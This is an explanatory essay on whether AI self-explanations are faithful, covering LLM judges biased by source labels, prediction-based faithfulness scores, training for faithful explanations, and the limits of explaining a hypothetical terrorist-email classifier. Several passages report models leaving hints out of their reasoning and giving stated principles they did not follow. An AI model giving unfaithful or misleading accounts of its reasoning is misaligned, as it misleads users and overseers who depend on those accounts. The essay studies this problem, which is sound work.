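Reasoning models write out a series of steps before they answer. These steps look like a record of how the model reached its answer. Researchers have tested whether the record is faithful by adding a hint to the question, such as a suggestion that a certain option is correct. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful record should mention the hint. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) reports that Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that language models often left out such hints, and that Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that the leading reasoning models of that time also seldom mentioned them.

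Tapwal and colleagues studied language models as judges, which compare two texts and choose the better one or call it a tie. Companies and researchers use such judges because human judges are slow and expensive. In most of the experiments, the team gave the judges two summaries that the same language model had written with the same content in different words, labeling one as written by a language model and the other as written by an older kind of program. Because the labels were unrelated to quality, a reliable judge should have ignored them.

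The five judges were small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first saw the summaries with the labels swapped, and then learned the true labels. They changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases, although the summaries were the same. False labels also affected some explanations even when the verdict was the same as it had been without labels. About 43% of Mistral's explanations used language that matched the label, compared with 25% to 35% for Llama and at most about 10% for the other three.

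The researchers tried two remedies. In the first, the judge had to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. It still changed its verdict in 76% to 82% of cases after it was shown the true labels. In the second, the judge first wrote notes on each criterion with quotations from the texts. It could not change these notes afterwards, and had to base its scores and verdict on them alone. This reduced the share of changed verdicts to between 5% and 22%.

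With the second remedy, judges also called 82% to 94% of the unlabelled pairs ties, which left fewer preferences for a label to reverse. Ties are the right answer for summaries with the same content, and they can't fully explain the improvement, because the first remedy produced ties in 71% to 84% of cases but barely reduced the changes of verdict.

Similarly, padding one summary with redundant text made the judge more likely to choose it, by 4 to 11 percentage points with an ordinary prompt and by 9 to 14 points when the judge only had to consider the criteria. With fixed notes, the increase was at most 2 points. Considering the criteria may have strengthened the effect of padding because a judge can count extra length as completeness.

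Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and larger models may behave differently. The fixed notes also don't guarantee a faithful explanation. The judge sees the labels while it chooses quotations, so a label can influence which ones it picks, much as a selector's hidden decision could influence which words it chose in the beer reviews.

### Predicting the model's next answer

Tests with hints depend on catching a model when something improper has influenced it. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that such tests become less informative as models improve and make fewer of these mistakes. They propose testing instead whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to similar questions.

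They turned seven datasets into short descriptions that a model had to classify, for example by predicting whether an employee would soon leave a company. An observer, itself a language model, saw one description and the model's answer. It then predicted the model's answer for another person from the same dataset, usually one who differed in at most two features. It made this prediction once without the model's explanation and once with it. The score is

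(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raised the observer's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the score would be 0.10/0.30, or 33%, because the explanations would have eliminated a third of the observer's errors.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of descriptions, with five observers. Explanations raised the observers' accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which gives scores between 11% and 36.5%. Using the models' written reasoning instead of the explanations they gave users led to the same conclusion.

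Any sensible explanation might help an observer, whoever wrote it. The researchers therefore also had other models explain the same answers, using only models that had given those answers too. A model's own explanations were consistently more helpful, even when the other model was stronger. This is the best evidence here that self-explanations contain more than a plausible story about the text. It doesn't show that they describe the calculation behind the answer, but a user may care more about what the model will do with the next case.

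Scores rose steadily with model size among the six Qwen 3 models and tended to rise among the Gemma 3 models, but showed no clear trend with size among the commercial models.

Explanations misled all five observers in 15.1% of cases for the smallest Qwen 3 model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would drive on again.

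Most of the misleading explanations seem to have had a different cause from the hidden bias this example suggests. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts. When the models predicted income, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common if the second person had a different level of education, while a change of sex, race or age made practically no difference.

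These results come from short descriptions with a few clear features, where a rule such as "low pay and overtime make people leave" can apply directly to the next case. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. Explanations from two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, did not help any of five observers predict the models' behaviour. Ordinary e-mails and reviews have fewer clear-cut features than employee records, so it is uncertain which findings apply better to them.

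The observers in both studies were language models, and people may use explanations differently. Madsen and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which people found self-explanations very convincing, but the convincing ones were no more useful for predicting the model's behaviour. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests people and language models on the same prediction task.

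### Training models to explain themselves

A developer can also reward a model for faithful explanations. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method that inserts something into a text and has the model classify and explain the text with and without the insertion. The method rewards the model for mentioning the insertion only if the insertion changed the label, and for leaving it out otherwise. Mentioning every insertion is a bad strategy because many don't change the label.

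However, the reward covers only insertions, so a model might learn to report conspicuous additions without becoming more faithful about the rest of the text. Madsen and colleagues had recommended training on one form of explanation and testing on another, so that an improvement would reflect a more general ability. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) examines whether training generalizes in this way, using keyword lists, blacked-out words and rewritten texts.

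Training can also make explanations more persuasive without making them more accurate. In *Would this change your answer?*, the trained models' explanations helped weak observers predict the models' behaviour but made strong observers worse at it. The trained models made confident, specific claims about what would have changed their answers, and these claims were often wrong.

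## The terrorist e-mail worked through: what an analyst is not told

Knight's terrorist classifier is hypothetical, so this section uses invented numbers to work out what its explanations would leave out. Suppose the classifier screens 10 million messages, 10 of them written by terrorists. It catches 99% of the terrorists' messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. These figures probably overstate how accurate such a classifier would be.

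### One flag in a thousand

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| From terrorists | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| From other people | 10,000 | 9,989,990 |

The analyst receives about 10,010 flagged messages, of which about 10 come from terrorists, so roughly one flag in a thousand is correct. At five minutes per message, one person would need almost 21 weeks of 40 hours to check them all.

The flag is still informative, because it raises the chance that the sender is a terrorist from one in a million to about one in a thousand. Catching all 10 terrorists would hardly change this figure. For half of the flags to be right, the classifier would have to cut its false flags a thousandfold, to about one in every million innocent messages.

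David Gunning told Knight that false alarms like these were the reason to give analysts explanations. But explanations can help analysts sort true alarms from false ones only if they differ between the two. Suppose a plotter writes, "The package will be at the station on Friday. Tell nobody." A reporter writes to her editor, "Police say the package was meant for the station on Friday. Can we run it tonight?" The classifier flags both e-mails and highlights "package", "station" and "Friday" in each.

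The classifier flagged the e-mail because of the highlighted words, so they add little evidence beyond the flag. Most of the 10,000 false alarms also contain suspicious words, or the classifier would not have flagged them. An analyst who treats the flag and the highlights as two separate signs of guilt counts the same evidence twice.

Similar training examples have the same weakness. The nearest one to both messages might be an intercepted note about a parcel and a railway platform. The note does resemble them, but the analyst can't tell how many innocent messages resemble it just as closely.

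A confidence score could be even more misleading. Terrorist messages are rare, so developers might train the classifier on equal numbers of terrorist and innocent ones. A probability of 0.999 would then be correct if terrorists wrote half of all mail. In real mail, the odds that a message is from a terrorist are about a million times lower, so the same message has only about a one in a thousand chance of being from one.

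Knight wrote that analysts will be reluctant to act on information without some reasoning. When 999 flags in 1,000 are wrong, this reluctance is a useful safeguard, and an explanation does harm if it makes analysts equally more willing to act on the reporter's e-mail and the plotter's. This is a real risk, because people judging hotel reviews followed a classifier's label more often when it came with highlights, even random ones.

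### What a fuller display could add

The shortest and most useful addition is a line saying that about one flag in a thousand has turned out to be right. Someone has to investigate past flags to get this figure, and with so few terrorists that takes a lot of work. An agency that investigated 1,000 flags would still have a 37% chance of finding no terrorists. It would also learn nothing about the terrorists' messages that the classifier missed, because nobody investigates unflagged messages.

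The display could show evidence against the decision. "Police say" may have lowered the reporter's score, leaving it barely above the threshold, while the plotter's score was far above it. An analyst can't see this difference from the identical highlights, but could if the display included the signed weights, the total score and the threshold.

An explanation could also show how the three words combine. The analyst doesn't know whether "package" would have been enough alone or only together with "station", because a classifier that requires both words and one that requires either can produce the same highlights. A program could run the classifier on all eight combinations of the three words and print the results in a table. This works only for a few words, because 20 words have more than a million combinations.

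Deleting "station" might clear the reporter's message, and so might deleting "Friday". The display could say how many such explanations the search found.

Information outside the text may matter more than any of the words. If the classifier uses the sender's address and the time of sending, the display can list them, much as a spam filter lists its tests. If it uses only the text, a faithful explanation can't include the fact that the message came from a newspaper's address, because the address didn't affect the decision. The analyst has to look up the address, which may be enough to decide the case.

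### What no short explanation can contain

Jeff Clune of the University of Wyoming told Knight that even a person's reasonable-sounding explanation "probably is incomplete", and that the same could be true of AI. Some of what is missing from the explanation of the reporter's message would not fit in any short display.

The analyst is not told which words are missing from the e-mail. If the classifier's vocabulary were as large as that of the classifier for adult web pages, the message would lack over 73,000 of its words. Adding "headline" or "quote" might have lowered the score enough to prevent the flag. A display can suggest one or two such additions, but a complete account would have to cover most of the vocabulary, including words that affect the score only in combination.

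The analyst is also not told how reliable the training labels are. A "terrorist" label might mean that a court convicted the sender, that police found the message in a seized mailbox, or only that an earlier analyst was suspicious. If earlier analysts suspected every message about packages and stations, the classifier has learned to flag such messages too. The similar training examples then look like independent confirmation, although their labels come from those same analysts. The "innocent" labels are probably no better, since nobody can read millions of messages to check them.

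The labels could also reflect uneven scrutiny. The European Union's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) found in *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026) that moderation by authorities and platforms can disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often receives less scrutiny. A classifier trained on such decisions could learn to treat ordinary Arabic words as suspicious. The display could show who labelled each example and on what evidence, but checking whether the labels are right would require a separate investigation.

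### Would the classifier have flagged it without this?

An analyst who sees that a feature received many points may conclude that the classifier would not have flagged the message without it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for many methods this conclusion may be no more reliable than a guess. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

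- **Completeness:** the points for all the features add up to the classifier's score for this message minus its average score for some reference messages.
- **Linearity:** if the score is a sum of separate contributions, one for each feature, each feature gets the points it would get if its contribution were the whole score.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. To see why they cause trouble, suppose that a classifier's score depends only on the time of sending and that it flags messages above 4.5. The reporter's message went out at noon, and the only reference message went out at 2 a.m. Here are two possible classifiers:

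| Time of sending | Score, classifier A | Score, classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 a.m. | 3 | 3 |
| 11 a.m. | 5 | 6 |
| Noon | 5 | 5 |
| 1 p.m. | 5 | 4 |

The time of sending gets 5 − 3 = 2 points with either classifier. But if the reporter had waited an hour, A would still have flagged her message and B would not have. The points come from comparing noon with 2 a.m., so they can't be used to predict the result at 1 p.m.

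In general, someone wants to know which of two behaviours a classifier has near the message, such as "flat" or "falling", and has only the points to go by. Call *specificity* the lowest chance of a correct answer among all the classifiers with the first behaviour, and *sensitivity* the lowest chance among all those with the second. The theorem says that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always answering "flat" gives 1 and 0. No rule based on the points can guarantee better, because for any two behaviours there are classifiers that differ in exactly those behaviours but give the feature the same points.

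The theorem assumes, first, that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and that some reference values lie outside the range being asked about. Second, it assumes that the classifier comes from a family flexible enough to combine the behaviour being asked about with a simple pattern of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition. Linear classifiers don't, and for them the points do answer the question.

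Because of its first assumption, the theorem as stated doesn't cover keywords. The time of sending varies continuously, but "package" is either in the message or not. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof would extend to features with more than a few distinct values. Word weights can still mislead for a simpler reason. In the "or" classifier, both words had positive weights, although deleting only one would change nothing.

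The theorem also describes the worst case, and the methods might work better on real classifiers. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used the points to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME and simple gradients, which examine only the area around the example, did much better on some of the tables, but on images every method did about as well as guessing. None of the datasets contained text, so the experiments don't show how well word weights work in practice.

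Testing the classifier directly gets around the theorem. To find out whether it would have flagged the message without "station", someone can delete the word and run the classifier again. One run is enough to answer that question, but not to find out what would have happened if the reporter had written something else instead.

A continuous feature needs more runs. Suppose the output can change by at most L for each unit of the feature, and the analyst wants to detect any change of at least ε within a distance δ. Bilodeau and colleagues show that n runs at random values detect such a change with probability

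1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

and never report a change that isn't there. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a probability of 92%. The number grows quickly when several features can change together. In the paper's example with ten features, a probability of over 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs.

An analyst could therefore learn more from a button that reruns the classifier on an edited message than from a longer list of weights. This requires access to the classifier, and the analyst has to choose which edits to try. The result also shows only how the classifier behaves. If deleting "station" clears both messages, the analyst still doesn't know which one came from the plotter.

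Direct tests also help protect against dishonest developers, who can build a classifier whose explanations show innocuous reasons instead of the real ones.

### Explanations for extremist content in practice

The tested systems most similar to the terrorist classifier are ProtoTEx and toxic-comment classifiers, which work on public texts. For suspicious e-mail, SpamAssassin's itemised report is still a good example to follow, although its rules detect spam rather than terrorist plots.

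Platforms can also recognise extremist files without analysing their text. They compare each upload with a database of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of files that someone has already identified as illegal. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, has run such a database for years. According to *Neue Strategie*, a German news article from 2026, the European Commission wants Europol, the EU's police agency, to build its own.

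The matching file in the database is a very good example-based explanation of a block, because it is the actual reason for the block. But it doesn't explain why someone added that file to the database, and the match is the same whether a supporter uploads a propaganda video or a reporter uploads the identical file as evidence.

### What EU law requires a host to tell a user

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021) on terrorist content, which is still in force, covers services that make users' material available to the public. It excludes e-mail and private messaging, so it would not help the reporter with her e-mail, but it could apply if she posted the same words publicly.

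Under this regulation, a national authority can order a host to remove terrorist content within one hour. The order must contain "a sufficiently detailed statement of reasons" and name the type of terrorist content. The host must inform the user of the removal and, if the user asks, provide the reasons or a copy of the order. The authority can forbid these disclosures for up to six weeks on grounds of public security, and can extend the ban by another six weeks.

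A host may also remove material through its own measures. It doesn't have to use automated tools under the regulation, but if it does, it must provide safeguards against wrong removals, particularly human oversight. Users can complain, and the host must reply within two weeks and give reasons if it rejects the complaint.

Material published for journalism, education, art or research does not count as terrorist content, and the regulation calls for assessing its "true purpose". The highlights on "package", "station" and "Friday" do not show the e-mail's purpose.

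The Digital Services Act applies more widely. In the 2022 text from the Council of the European Union, a host that removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, because of illegal content or a breach of its terms must give the user "a clear and specific statement of reasons". This statement must include:

- the facts and circumstances behind the decision
- any use of automated means to detect the content or make the decision
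- the law or term in question, and why the content violates it
- the ways to challenge the decision.

The duty does not extend to official orders against illegal content or to deceptive bulk advertising, so spammers are not entitled to reasons.

None of these provisions specifically requires a list of keywords, their weights or any training examples. The reasons must be as precise as reasonably possible and allow the user to contest the decision. A user could argue that this sometimes requires the host to name the decisive words, but a host can probably comply by saying which rule the post broke, without explaining how its classifier works.

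The Act comes closest to requiring the missing false-alarm rate in its rules on annual public reports, where hosts other than small companies must publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. These indicators may not show a user how often flags are wrong. If a host ran the imaginary classifier on public posts, it could truthfully report an error rate of 0.1% even though 999 of every 1,000 flags were wrong.

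Enforcement figures don't fill this gap either. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights* (2026) says that 30% of 165 million appeals to platforms over two years led to a reversal. Users who appeal probably have better cases than those who don't, so the share of all decisions that were wrong may be much lower. The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* cites a Commission evaluation that counted more than 3,400 removal orders between July 2023 and October 2026. As of April 2025, 92% of orders had led to removal, but this figure measures how often hosts complied rather than whether the authorities were right.

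A false alarm can also have worse consequences than a deleted post. Under the Digital Services Act, a host that suspects a crime threatening someone's life must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities and provide "all relevant information available". If the suspicion comes from a classifier, this information should include how often the classifier's flags are right, but the Act does not say so.
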